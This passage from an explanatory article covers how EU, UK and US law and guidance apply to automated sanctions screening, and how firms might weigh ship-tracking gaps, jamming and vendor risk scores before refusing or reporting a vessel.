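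Governments could take on some of the risk. Just Security, a national security law site, argues that the United States will need new ways to share risk with banks and the customers they exclude. It cites two isolated precedents: a transfer to North Korea through the Federal Reserve in support of nuclear talks, and the "ill-fated" Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement, meant to let companies sell food and medicine to Iran. The site says the Treasury's strategy discussed neither, but finds that the Treasury now puts more weight on the government's own part in causing de-risking. In the example at the start, a guarantee against the £160,000 penalty would remove the bank's financial reason to refuse, but also leave it little reason to investigate, so a government would have to make the guarantee conditional on a proper review.

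## What laws and supervisors require of automated screening

Sanctions law prohibits certain conduct and mostly leaves firms to decide how to avoid it. It sets no matching threshold and does not limit how many alerts an analyst may close in an hour. Binding rules about the software come from data protection and money-laundering law. Supervisors also issue guidance, which mainly affects how an authority judges a firm after a breach. The most specific rule, an EU requirement for human review of automated decisions about customers, takes effect on 10 July 2027.

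### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. This right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or where the person has explicitly agreed. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

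The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In such cases, a vendor cannot rely on the argument that it only supplies a score and its client makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant whom a lender then turned down. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had worked out the score and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

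The outcome therefore depends on how firms use a score. Suppose a vendor flags 50 of a bank's applicants as possible sanctions matches. The score has in effect made the decision if the bank turns away 48 of them without further inquiry, but not if analysts compare birth dates and accept 49. Since nearly all name alerts are false, a bank that reviews them properly will accept most of the people its software flags. The car dealership that turned Sergio Ramirez away over a TransUnion alert would have been in a much weaker position under EU law, at least if it treated every alert that way. The judgment was about credit scores, so applying it to name matching is an inference, but Article 22 covers automated processing of any kind.

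Adding a human reviewer does not automatically take a decision outside Article 22. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in February 2018, the reviewer should have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and consider all the relevant data. A contractor who can't see the customer's full record would struggle to meet that standard. The guidelines also treat a decision as fully automated if someone routinely applies the software's result without any real influence over it. But they don't address how many of the software's errors the reviewer catches, and experiments on automation bias suggest that even a reviewer with full authority may miss many. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has a similar test, based on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

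### Human intervention from July 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) sets money-laundering rules that banks and other "obliged entities" must apply directly, without waiting for national laws. It matters for sanctions because the customer checks it requires include comparing customers and their owners with asset-freeze lists. The provision on automated decisions is paragraph 5 of the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024). It allows firms to make decisions through automated processes, including AI, on three conditions:

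- The system uses only data that the firm obtained through its customer due diligence.
- Certain decisions are subject to "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate.
- The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report of suspicious activity.

The second condition covers some of the decisions that follow an alert, but not all of them.

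| Decision | Does Article 76(5) require human intervention? |
|---|---|
| Opening or refusing an account | Yes |
| Closing an existing account | Yes |
| Carrying out or refusing a one-off transaction for someone without an account | Yes |
| Increasing or reducing the checks on a customer | Yes |
| Holding or rejecting one payment by an existing customer | Not listed |
| Refusing to deal with a ship whose owner is not a customer | Not listed |

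A bank could therefore let software close every alert on its existing customers' payments without breaching this condition, but it would still be liable for any payment to a sanctioned payee that the software let through.

For new customers, the condition of human intervention applies to acceptances as well as refusals. It is not met if a language model dismisses an alert and the account then opens automatically. The models in Huyut's test could do the first review at an EU bank, but they could not make the final decision on a new customer. The condition applies whether or not the customer complains, whereas under the GDPR a person has to ask for human intervention.

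Taken literally, the requirement means that a bank opening 100,000 accounts a year through an app would need a person to look at every one. At two minutes each, that is about 3,300 hours, or two full-time staff, and two minutes may be too short for meaningful intervention. Banks may argue that a person need only approve the rules in advance and check a sample. That is difficult to reconcile with the wording, which covers "any decision" of the listed kinds, because checking a sample can correct only the decisions in it.

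The exception for suspicious activity reports limits the right to an explanation. A bank that refuses a customer and also reports them to the authorities can't explain the report to them, so some of the people most affected may be given the least information.

Article 76 also restricts how firms use data about criminal offences. They must have procedures that distinguish allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. A single score for bad publicity, such as the 0-to-1 score from the web-searching agent described earlier, loses these distinctions unless the written justification keeps them.

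According to Arendt's *Regulation on prevention of use of financial system for ML/TF purposes (AMLR)*, the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority was due to issue guidelines by 10 July 2026 on firms' internal controls, including how many staff they assign to compliance.

### The AI Act and European banking guidelines

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An annex lists many of these by use, including AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or prices their life and health insurance, but not sanctions screening by private firms. The creditworthiness entry also exempts tools that detect financial fraud. A screening tool is therefore probably not high-risk unless it also has one of the listed uses. If it is not high-risk, its provider has no duty under the Act to help analysts stay aware of automation bias.

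Providers of tools that do fall on the list now have more time to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. AI can also be classed as high-risk if it is a "safety component", a term the amendment aims to limit to AI that could harm people's health and safety or property. A vessel risk score used to decide on a payment would not obviously meet that definition.

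The European Banking Authority published guidelines on restrictive measures (the EU's term for sanctions) in November 2024, and they have applied since 30 December 2025. The authority expects payment and crypto firms to calibrate screening to their own exposure to sanctions, including how loosely the software matches names, and to have procedures for investigating alerts. A firm that outsources screening stays responsible for the result. The guidelines do not prescribe a threshold, so two banks can comply with different settings. Each should be able to explain its choice, and a bank would struggle to justify a threshold it had raised because it was short of analysts.

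### What OFAC expects of screening software

*A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments* (OFAC, 2019) describes what OFAC, the US sanctions agency, looks for in a compliance programme. OFAC's regulations don't require a formal programme, but the agency strongly encourages one and has often treated the lack of one as an aggravating factor. OFAC also says that a firm using screening software should calibrate it to its own risks and test it routinely.

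The framework also lists causes of past breaches, including faulty screening software. According to Abrigo's *Does Your Compliance Program Fit Within the OFAC Framework for Sanctions Compliance*, some firms failed to load new list entries, some left out identifiers such as bank codes, and some missed variant spellings such as "Habana" for Havana. Software can also fail because it never reads the relevant document. IHS Markit's *OFAC Framework for Compliance Controls* describes a case in which a bank's filter did not pick up references to sanctioned parties in documents the bank already held.

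A firm with an effective compliance programme is still liable for a breach, but the programme can reduce the penalty, and OFAC may also consider it when deciding whether the breach was "egregious". Under OFAC's enforcement guidelines, at the amounts in force in 2025, the starting penalty for a $1 million breach that the firm did not report itself is normally $2 million if the breach is egregious and $377,700 if it is not. Test results for its screening software can therefore help a bank's case with OFAC, even if the software missed the payment in question.

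### AIS gaps in official guidance

Authorities do not treat an AIS gap as proof of evasion. Under International Maritime Organization guidelines from 2015, a ship's master may switch AIS off if broadcasting would endanger the ship, and should record the reason in the logbook. In a May 2020 maritime advisory, OFAC, the State Department and the Coast Guard warned about disabled AIS but accepted that safety concerns and poor transmission can also cause gaps. Windward's *2025 OFAC Advisory* (2025) calls the 2020 advisory a turning point, though Windward sells the kind of monitoring such advisories encourage.

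The current American text on Iranian oil is OFAC's *Guidance for Shipping and Maritime Stakeholders on Detecting and Mitigating Iranian Oil*, issued on 16 April 2025. A 2026 Baltic Exchange notice, *US OFAC issues new sanctions and advisory notice on Iranian oil products*, still refers to it. A crew that disables AIS for a legitimate safety reason should document the circumstances and share the documents with the ship's owner, charterer, manager and flag registry as appropriate. This suits a crew that chose to switch off AIS near Hormuz, but it is less useful to one whose signal was jammed, because that crew may not know until later that its position reports had stopped.

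OFAC's wording becomes firmer as the evidence accumulates. If a ship seems to have manipulated its AIS data, or shows AIS abnormalities in a high-risk area, firms "should consider investigating". If manipulation occurs alongside other signs of the Iranian oil trade, such as a long silence in a high-risk area or a certificate of origin from certain countries, firms should carry out enhanced checks before continuing with the business.

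Ships A and B from the earlier scoring example both had 60 points, but a firm would treat them differently under this guidance. Ship A had gaps caused by poor reception, which call for an inquiry at most. Ship B broadcast a false position and then transferred cargo with a listed vessel, so a firm would be expected to make enhanced checks if there was any reason to suspect Iranian oil.

OFAC also gives examples of these checks. A shipowner might ask the charterer for current and earlier certificates of origin and audit the voyage history. A firm loading oil from another ship can ask when that ship's tank was last empty, and a laboratory can test a cargo sample for chemical signatures of Iranian oil fields. A shipment of sanctioned Iranian oil often goes through three to five ship-to-ship transfers. OFAC considers this many transfers a strong risk factor because they make little commercial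 sense.

Flag registries can also use Long-Range Identification and Tracking, a separate system through which ships report their positions to the authorities. It can show where a ship was while its AIS was off, but a jammed or spoofed satellite receiver could affect both. Most banks and charterers cannot access it directly and would have to ask the registry.

In Britain, OFSI's maritime guidance, first issued in 2020, lists disabled or manipulated AIS, ship-to-ship transfers and false documents among the practices firms should look out for. Under the guidance, firms can scale their checks to their own risks.

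### Model-risk guidance for American banks

Bank supervisors also issue guidance on the errors that statistical models can cause. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the general guidance of 2011 and a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance. Two other US banking agencies issued the same text. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

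The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory. This definition excludes many screening tools. The agencies also exclude generative and agentic AI because they consider it too new and fast-changing.

| Tool | Does the 2026 guidance cover it? |
|---|---|
| Rule that closes an alert if birth dates are ten years apart | No, because it is a fixed rule |
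| Vessel score that adds up points | Probably not, if it is simple arithmetic |
| Machine-learning triage of alerts | Yes |
| Language model that discounts or escalates alerts | No, because it is generative AI |
| Agent that searches for evidence and drafts a reason | No, because it is agentic AI |

Fuzzy matching is harder to classify because counting edits between two names is a fixed procedure, but a bank may have used statistics to choose the threshold.

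So the older technique has more guidance than the newer ones that might replace it. The Federal Reserve tells banks to apply their ordinary risk management to tools outside the guidance, but does not explain what that means for a language model. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, promises a request for information on AI "in the near future". For now, bankers have to sort out many of the concerns themselves, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026).

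Under the guidance, a bank that extends a covered model to a new use should consider further analysis and review its controls. That would apply to a bank that had used a triage score only to rank alerts and then began to suppress alerts with it. Banks should also consider risks that several covered models share, such as the dependence of two vessel scores on the same AIS feed.

Another principle, outcomes analysis, compares a model's outputs with what really happened, which a bank can seldom do for vessel scores.

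The guidance is not enforceable. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice.

### A vendor's score as a defence

None of these authorities accepts a vendor's score alone as a defence. OFAC acted against Apple, which blamed its screening tool, and MidFirst, which had misunderstood its vendor's service. The Federal Reserve expects banks to validate the products they buy, using their own staff or outsiders, even if the vendor won't disclose its code or method.

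The banking industry has accepted the same principle. Under the Wolfsberg Group's 2022 principles on AI, banks are responsible for decisions that rely on AI, whether they built the system or bought it. The Group's 2019 guidance on screening was the only public document comparable to OFAC's framework at the time, according to KYC360's *OFAC's Compliance Framework*.

OFSI kept strict civil liability when it revised its enforcement policy in 2026, but a risk score can still affect the size of a fine. OFSI gives credit for careful, good-faith research into who owns or controls a company. A vendor's clean result could form part of that research, but would carry more weight if the firm had tested the product and looked into any conflicting evidence.

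EU law is more lenient, since the 2014 regulation behind most of the EU's Russia-related asset freezes excludes liability for anyone who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaching it. A clean score from a tested system would help a trader show that it had no cause for suspicion. But a trader that bought a score and ignored a bad result could find this harder to show. This gives firms a reason to refuse any ship with a bad score, or not to buy scores at all.

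The same regulation protects firms that freeze or withhold funds in good faith because they believe the regulation requires it, unless they are negligent. British law similarly protects anyone who reasonably believes they are complying with sanctions. These provisions are meant for mistakes about listed parties. A firm that withholds money only because an unlisted ship had a gap in its AIS tracking data would struggle to rely on them, since such a gap creates no duty to freeze anything.

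### Ship-owning companies and data protection

The GDPR protects people, not companies. A tanker commonly belongs to a company that owns nothing else. If a tracking provider wrongly puts that tanker in its worst band, the company has no right under the GDPR to see the score, correct the record or demand human review. *SCHUFA* doesn't apply, because the score describes a ship, not a person. The law under which Ramirez sued TransUnion also protects only consumers.

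A partial exception applies if the provider raised the ship's score because of its owner's personal connections. The owner can then ask for the personal data behind that link and have errors corrected, but the request would not reveal how many points came from AIS gaps or whether jamming caused the gaps.

Article 76(5) may also help some companies from 2027, because it gives the right to an explanation to "the customer", and a bank's customer can be a company. However, the article concerns personal data, so a bank could argue that the right covers only individuals. Even if it covers companies, a shipowner could use it only against its own bank or another obliged entity whose customer it is. If a bank refused to pay a coal trader because of the ship carrying the coal, Article 76(5) would not require it to give the ship's owner an explanation.

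Companies can sue for breach of contract or, in some countries, over false statements that damage their business. But they first have to find out that a score was the reason for a refusal. The main argument against giving them a right to know is that sanctions evaders could use it too. A shipowner who learned how long a gap in a ship's tracking signal must last before the software flags it could keep each gap shorter. This argument is strong against disclosing thresholds but much weaker against disclosing facts, such as whether a ship called at a particular port.

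### Traders, charterers and data providers

Sanctions apply to traders and charterers as well as banks, but a bank also has a supervisor that can inspect its screening before a breach occurs. The FCA tested firms' systems with sanctioned names and found gaps that the firms had missed. An oil trader with the same faulty settings would probably learn of them only through its own testing or after a breach.

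The EU's new money-laundering regulation will do little to change this. Its obliged entities include banks, life insurers, casinos and dealers in precious metals, but not crude oil traders, charterers or marine insurers as such. Marine insurers do have financial supervisors, and the FCA's review discussed one insurer's inquiry into a ship. Charterers usually have no such supervisor, although they often see a vessel alert before the bank does.

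Data providers are less directly supervised. Pole Star compares its vessel index with credit ratings. The EU registers and supervises credit rating agencies, and in 2024 it adopted rules for firms that rate companies on environmental and social grounds, but it has no comparable regime for firms that rate ships. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires EU banks to include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers, but it mainly covers whether services are secure and available, not whether a vessel score is accurate.

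Bank supervisors can influence these providers indirectly by expecting banks to validate what they buy. A provider that supplies a large bank may have to answer detailed questions about its error rates, but no supervisor requires a charterer that buys the same score to ask those questions. OFAC addresses its 2025 guidance to charterers, insurers and shipowners as well as banks, but it does not routinely examine their software. It can require better screening as part of a settlement, but only after an apparent breach.

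## What a maritime signal should be allowed to decide

Sanctions law specifies what a firm must do about a listed ship, but mostly leaves the firm to decide how much an AIS gap or a high risk grade should count against an unlisted one. It is reasonable for a firm to require more evidence for decisions that would do more harm to an innocent ship and be harder to reverse.

Let *L* be the loss to an innocent ship, *B* the harm a decision prevents if the ship is evading sanctions, and *p* the probability that it is. The decision does more good than harm if:

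*p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *B*)

Suppose stopping an evasive voyage prevents £1 million of harm and refusing an innocent ship costs its owner £400,000. Refusal then makes sense only if the chance of evasion is above 29%. In the earlier example of 10,000 voyages, that chance was 22% after an AIS gap in normal reception and 7% after a gap during jamming, so a gap alone would not justify refusal in either case. Asking the owner for an explanation might cost £200, so if the answer would expose an evader, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of evasion is above 0.02%. These amounts are invented, but the two thresholds are so far apart that other plausible amounts would still make the threshold for asking lower than the threshold for refusal.

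### A ladder of decisions

No authority publishes a ladder like the one below, so the last column shows which limits have a published basis and which are inferred from the evidence on false signals.

| Decision | Least evidence needed | Is one automated signal enough? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner to explain | A gap or odd position that could hide a port call or cargo transfer | Yes | Standard contract clause, industry advice |
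| Watch the ship more closely | The same, with an end date | Yes | Inference |
| Delay a deal or payment | A specific question that someone can answer during the delay | Only for a short hold | Inference |
| Refuse a deal | Two independent kinds of evidence, one from outside AIS, and a chance for the owner to reply | No | Inference, consistent with an OFAC example |
| Report to an authority | A suspicion that a person has examined, or whatever the law requires | No, unless the law says otherwise | Inference |
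| End a relationship | Deliberate manipulation of AIS | No | Standard contract clause, OFAC advice |
| Propose a sanctions listing | Independent records of the ship's identity, its cargo and who controls it | No | Inference |

BIMCO, an international shipping association, offers a model for the first step in its *AIS Switch Off Clause 2021*, a standard term for charter contracts. A charterer that reasonably believes an owner has misused AIS must ask for an explanation, and the owner has 72 hours to give one. BIMCO does not want charterers to ask about every lapse. IHS Markit's *Sanctions advisories for the maritime industry*, which draws on interviews with banks, suggests looking closely at gaps of 10 hours or more, because a ship-to-ship transfer takes 10 to 15 hours on average. It also treats a gap as important only if the ship could have reached a port or met a similar vessel in that time.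 Some North Korean transfers took slightly less than 10 hours, so a shorter gap should not clear a ship automatically.

Closer monitoring does the ship no harm at first, but the owner doesn't know about it and so can't correct a mistake. A delay is more harmful. A firm should impose one only while someone is seeking specific information, such as a terminal's loading record, because a delay with no inquiry under way amounts to a refusal.

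OFAC gives the example of a hypothetical insurer that rejects a shipowner's claim after finding earlier reports of illicit transfers by the charterers, satellite images that suggest a concealed transfer, and an apparently false certificate of origin. OFAC doesn't present this evidence as the minimum needed for refusal, and a charterer that hasn't signed a contract can usually refuse a ship for any reason. Requiring two kinds of evidence before refusing would be the firm's own policy.

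Some laws require a firm to report a mere suspicion, and the ladder can't override them. But the firm should state in its report where the evidence came from, so that nobody mistakes the authority's reply for independent confirmation, as could have happened with OFAC's letter about the *Omnia*.

Published advice differs slightly on when to end a relationship. Steamship Mutual's *BIMCO has published an AIS Switch-Off Clause* (2021) quotes OFAC's recommendation that contracts allow termination for "a pattern of multiple instances of AIS manipulation". BIMCO's clause allows termination after one breach, but only if the owner knowingly broke the rules on AIS. An owner who switches AIS off because of pirates and forgets to switch it on again has not breached the clause. Neither standard supports termination on a gap alone, because OFAC's requires a pattern of manipulation and BIMCO's depends on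 what the owner knew, which software can't tell from a gap.

A wrong listing does the most damage. The United States listed the tanker *Kallista* and its Greek manager, Altomare, in November 2025 over alleged shipments of Iranian oil, then removed both on 21 January 2026, according to the Federal Register notice (2026). A former US official called that reversal "unusually" quick in Lloyd's List's *Ofac lifts sanctions on Greek shipowner targeted in identity theft scheme*. A listing can also affect ships that had no part in the alleged conduct. In 2019 the United States listed a tanker's owner and six of the owner's ships for three months over that one tanker's role in a Venezuelan oil shipment, as FreightWaves' *Italian tankers removed from OFAC's embargo list* reports.

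Governments decide on listings, but outside researchers can supply evidence. C4ADS (2025), a research group, combined AIS data with satellite images, company registers and flag records to trace who controlled a network of 56 ships. A proposal for listing should rest on a file of this kind, which may also have to hold up in court. According to gCaptain, the EU's General Court annulled individual listings in 2025 because the Council had not provided enough evidence.

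### Evidence from outside AIS

Corroboration must come from a source that doesn't use the same AIS feed. In the 10,000-voyage example with normal reception, a gap raised the chance of evasion from 5% to 22%. If software then inferred a secret transfer from the same gap, a firm that counted this as a second, equally strong sign would calculate a 60% chance, even though it had no new evidence.

The second source should also be beyond the control of anyone who might have falsified the first. Lloyd's List's *Greek owner Altomare was target of Iranian hackers, tanker identity theft* found two ships broadcasting the *Kallista*'s identity numbers at the same time. The evidence suggests that one was a sanctioned tanker, the *Limas*, and that it also used the *Kallista*'s identity in leaked shipping papers. Those papers placed the *Kallista* in Iran, so they and one of the AIS tracks seemed to support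 each other.

Satellite images distinguished the two ships by showing the *Limas* arriving at a jetty on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, on 18 December 2024 and the *Kallista* unloading Saudi crude at Paradip in India the next day. Crowell & Moring's *Altomare SA and Kallista Removed from OFAC's SDN List* (2026) points out that OFAC did not confirm that it removed the *Kallista* because of identity theft. It is also unclear how much the leaked papers influenced the listing.

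Port records can serve the same purpose. IHS Markit describes a Danish prosecution over jet fuel for Syria, in which the tanker *Yaz* had stopped transmitting for several days. The gap suggested that the ship had visited Syria, and records from the port of Banias confirmed it.

Images are necessary to confirm a ship-to-ship transfer definitively, according to CSIS's *What the Bella-1 Teaches Us About Targeting Shadow Fleets*, but they often don't show which ships are involved. On the platform gCaptain describes, only about 11.3 million of 35 million detections have a ship's name attached.

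The analyst should also see each signal beside the grade, with its source and date, so that ships A and B from the earlier scoring example no longer look identical. This limit is an inference, though Hadjinikolis makes the related argument that tracking systems should record which positions they reject and why.

### Old flags and declared jamming

Old suspicions should expire, or a ship can keep losing business over something nobody confirmed. BIMCO's clause covers the six months before a ship reaches its first loading port, a period based on its drafters' experience of how long a pattern takes to emerge. A firm could use the same period for uncorroborated gaps, although applying it to risk scores is an inference. An expired suspicion would stop adding to the risk score but stay in the archive, because an investigator may need years of records to recognise a pattern. A change of owner should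 prompt a review but not erase the record, because evaders could otherwise clear a ship's history by selling it to a new shell company.

During declared jamming, a firm should suspend or sharply reduce the risk points for signal gaps and impossible positions. Otherwise its analysts will spend their time on innocent ships, such as those that, according to HFW's *Going dark*, went silent near Hormuz in 2026 for their own safety. The firm should decide in advance whose jamming notices it will accept, such as the Joint Maritime Information Center's, and record the area and the start and end times.

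The suspension should cover only the signals that jamming distorts. In *When red flags change meaning*, Klein (2026) writes that drifting, detours and false positions are more ambiguous in conflict zones than in peacetime, but painted-over IMO numbers and rapid changes of owner remain suspicious. Klein also warns that conflict can provide cover for illicit transfers, and recommends checking whether unrelated ships had the same trouble.

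An evader can exploit real interference. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) found that outside interference affected the tanker *Skipper* one July, and that its operators probably began falsifying its track a few hours later. A radar image showed no ship at the position the 333-metre tanker was broadcasting. A firm that suspends position signals should therefore still check a random sample of the affected ships against satellite images. Klein recommends changing the weight given to the signals but doesn't specify a procedure, so these details of the jamming rule are inferences.

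Klein suggests that consistent paperwork can settle a case when tracking data is unreliable. Such paperwork is useful only if the firm checks it with whoever issued it. The *Limas* carried a forged Panamanian certificate whose QR code led to the record of a third ship. The issuer may also be fraudulent. *U.S. Targets Fraudulent Ship Registries Used by Iran's Shadow Fleet* (Schuler, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States sanctioned a network accused of running fraudulent registries.

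### Reasons, replies and the power to overrule

An analyst who writes "high risk, score 82" has only recorded the software's rating. It would be more useful to write that the ship stopped broadcasting from 02:00 on 3 June to 08:00 on 4 June, that nearby ships were broadcasting normally, and that the terminal had no record of the claimed loading. A reviewer could check each statement, and the analyst would find it harder to accept the score without examining the evidence. The Wolfsberg Group already expects analysts to record their reasons, but the rule against citing the score is an inference from research on automation bias.

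Owners need a way to contest these facts. BIMCO's clause gives one to owners with a charter contract, and if an owner doesn't reply, the charterer must still establish the breach from other sources. Owners turned away by a bank or insurer often have no such contract. The bank or insurer should tell them the dates and the alleged conduct, unless the law forbids it, and give them about as long to reply as BIMCO's clause does. Altomare could show where the *Kallista* had been only because it knew which months were in dispute.

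If a shipowner successfully challenges a signal, the correction should also go to the data provider and every customer that received the error. Otherwise the owner has to dispute the same error with each firm. Official removals have a similar weakness. Henderson notes that ships the EU had delisted remained under sanctions elsewhere.

Finally, a named person should have the time and authority to overrule the grade in either direction. Without such a person, analysts may be able to escalate a ship but afraid to clear it. Several banks told IHS Markit that they leave AIS gaps and transfers to level 2 investigators because the work is too complex or slow for level 1. As an illustration, 20 ships a week at two hours each would take 40 hours, which is a full-time job that someone with five spare hours could not do. The need for this reviewer is an inference from the failures at banks described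 earlier.

### Testing the whole arrangement

A firm can test its analysts by planting cases with known answers among the real ones. Some should involve past evaders confirmed by port or court records, and others innocent ships caught in jamming. Someone outside the review team has to keep the answers and remove the cases before they affect a real customer. Thirty planted evaders would be a start, but even if analysts caught all of them, the true miss rate could be nearly 10%.

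A firm can also use planted cases to test whether analysts rely too much on the score. It gives two groups the same file, marked "high" for one and "low" for the other. If 70% of the first group refuse the ship and 30% of the second do, the grade alone has changed the decision in about 40% of cases. The firm could also give analysts two files that have the same grade but differ in one fact, such as a radar image. Analysts who decide both the same way are probably overlooking the evidence.

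Vendors' models should be tested in a separate trial run by someone the vendors don't pay. The organiser would choose ships that no vendor had used to develop its model, keep sister ships from the same fleet out of the development data, and ask factual questions, such as whether a tanker called at Kharg Island on a given day. The organiser would check the answers against port records and satellite images rather than sanctions lists, which may reflect the same AIS data. The trial should include lawful ships from the same waters and count every alert, including those on ships that no government has ever listed.

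The results should give error rates by region and ship type. Suppose a vendor wrongly flags 2% of 900 lawful Atlantic voyages and 60% of 100 in the Gulf. Its overall error rate is 7.8%, but a firm that trades only in the Gulf would have 60% of its lawful voyages wrongly flagged. Ship type matters because container ships, unlike tankers and bulk carriers, don't transfer cargo to each other at sea. IHS Markit reports that some banks treat AIS gaps as a low concern for container ships and a high concern for tankers and bulk carriers.

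One bank interviewed by IHS Markit withdrew a model of ship-to-ship transfers because of its false positives, and another put its behavioural checks on hold. Setting conditions in advance for switching a signal off would stop a firm from dropping a good one just because it was short of staff. For example, a firm could switch a signal off when it is less than twice as common on evasive voyages as on innocent ones. Such a signal raises a 5% chance of evasion to less than 10%.

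The firm can apply this rule without knowing who the evaders are. At most 100% of evasive voyages can have a gap, so if more than half of innocent voyages have one, the ratio of the two rates must be below two. Since most voyages are innocent, the share of all voyages with gaps is a good enough estimate of the innocent rate. The firm should turn the signal back on when that share falls and tests with planted cases confirm that the signal works again.

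No published trial seems to have tested these measures together in maritime screening. The use of planted cases comes from experiments on visual search, where similar methods had mixed results, so a firm should compare its error rates before and after adopting the measures.

### A tanker with a 30-hour gap

Suppose a charterer wants a tanker to load in ten days. The ship's tracking signal was missing for 30 hours in the Gulf last month, during declared jamming. A vendor rates the ship "high" risk, mainly because of the gap. Its papers are consistent and record that it loaded Iraqi crude at Basrah, and neither the ship nor its owner is on a sanctions list.

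Thirty hours is long enough for a transfer, so the charterer should ask for the ship's log and check the loading with the terminal. The 72 hours for a reply fit easily into the ten days. Nothing contradicts the clean papers, although they don't prove innocence.

In an otherwise identical case, a satellite photograph from the middle of the gap shows the tanker at an Iranian oil jetty. An analyst has identified it from its length and deck layout, a method that can work even on a disguised ship. According to gCaptain, analysts recognised the sanctioned tanker *Tasca* this way after its crew began repainting its red deck green.

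| Decision | Original facts | With the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner | Yes | Yes |
| Watch more closely | Yes, for up to six months | Yes |
| Delay signing | No | Yes, until the owner replies |
| Refuse the charter | No | Yes, unless independent evidence supports the owner's explanation |
| Report to an authority | No | Yes, where there is a duty or a suitable channel |
| End other contracts with the owner | No | Only if the inquiry shows deliberate manipulation |
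| Propose a listing | No | Not without evidence about the cargo and who controlled it |

The photograph changes whether the charterer should refuse the ship, because it doesn't depend on AIS and it contradicts the cargo papers. The vendor's grade was "high" in both versions. If there had been no jamming and no photograph, the charterer would have had good reason to buy a satellite image, but not enough reason to refuse the ship.

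### Objections

A compliance officer could reply that strict liability makes all this irrational for the firm, since refusing the tanker loses it one charter, while accepting an evader could cost it millions. That is true, and no internal procedure changes it. But the firm can record such a refusal as a commercial choice instead of a sanctions finding, and keep it out of any shared data, so that other firms don't mistake its caution for evidence against the ship. Supervisors could also ask firms how many unlisted ships they refused and why.

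Refusing a ship because of a weak signal also protects a firm less than it seems to. A firm that turned away the real *Kallista* could still have dealt with the *Limas* under another stolen name. Checking which physical ship was involved protects against both mistakes.

A harder objection is cost, since smaller banks told IHS Markit that ship-tracking tools were very expensive for them. But the ladder requires outside evidence only for the more harmful decisions, after the firm has cleared most ships with cheap questions. If images cost £500 each and 50 cases a year need one, the bill is £25,000, less than half the £60,000 assumed earlier for a single three-day delay. Sometimes no satellite passed overhead and the port won't answer, so the firm has to decide without corroboration. Under these rules, some evaders will get through. Refusing every such ship would stop them, but in a jammed area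 it would also block most lawful trade.

Evaders could also use a right to reply to learn what firms look for and prepare better papers. A firm can limit this by disclosing the alleged facts while keeping its thresholds and some of its sources secret. It should also ask for evidence that a terminal, port agent or registry can confirm directly. The people behind the *Limas* forged papers without the help of a right to reply, and a false explanation at least gives investigators a specific claim to check. Some evaders will still learn from the questions, for example that a firm has images of a particular anchorage. Where that could damage an official investigation, the authority should be able to delay the disclosure, but a firm should not be able to delay it merely because its evidence is weak.
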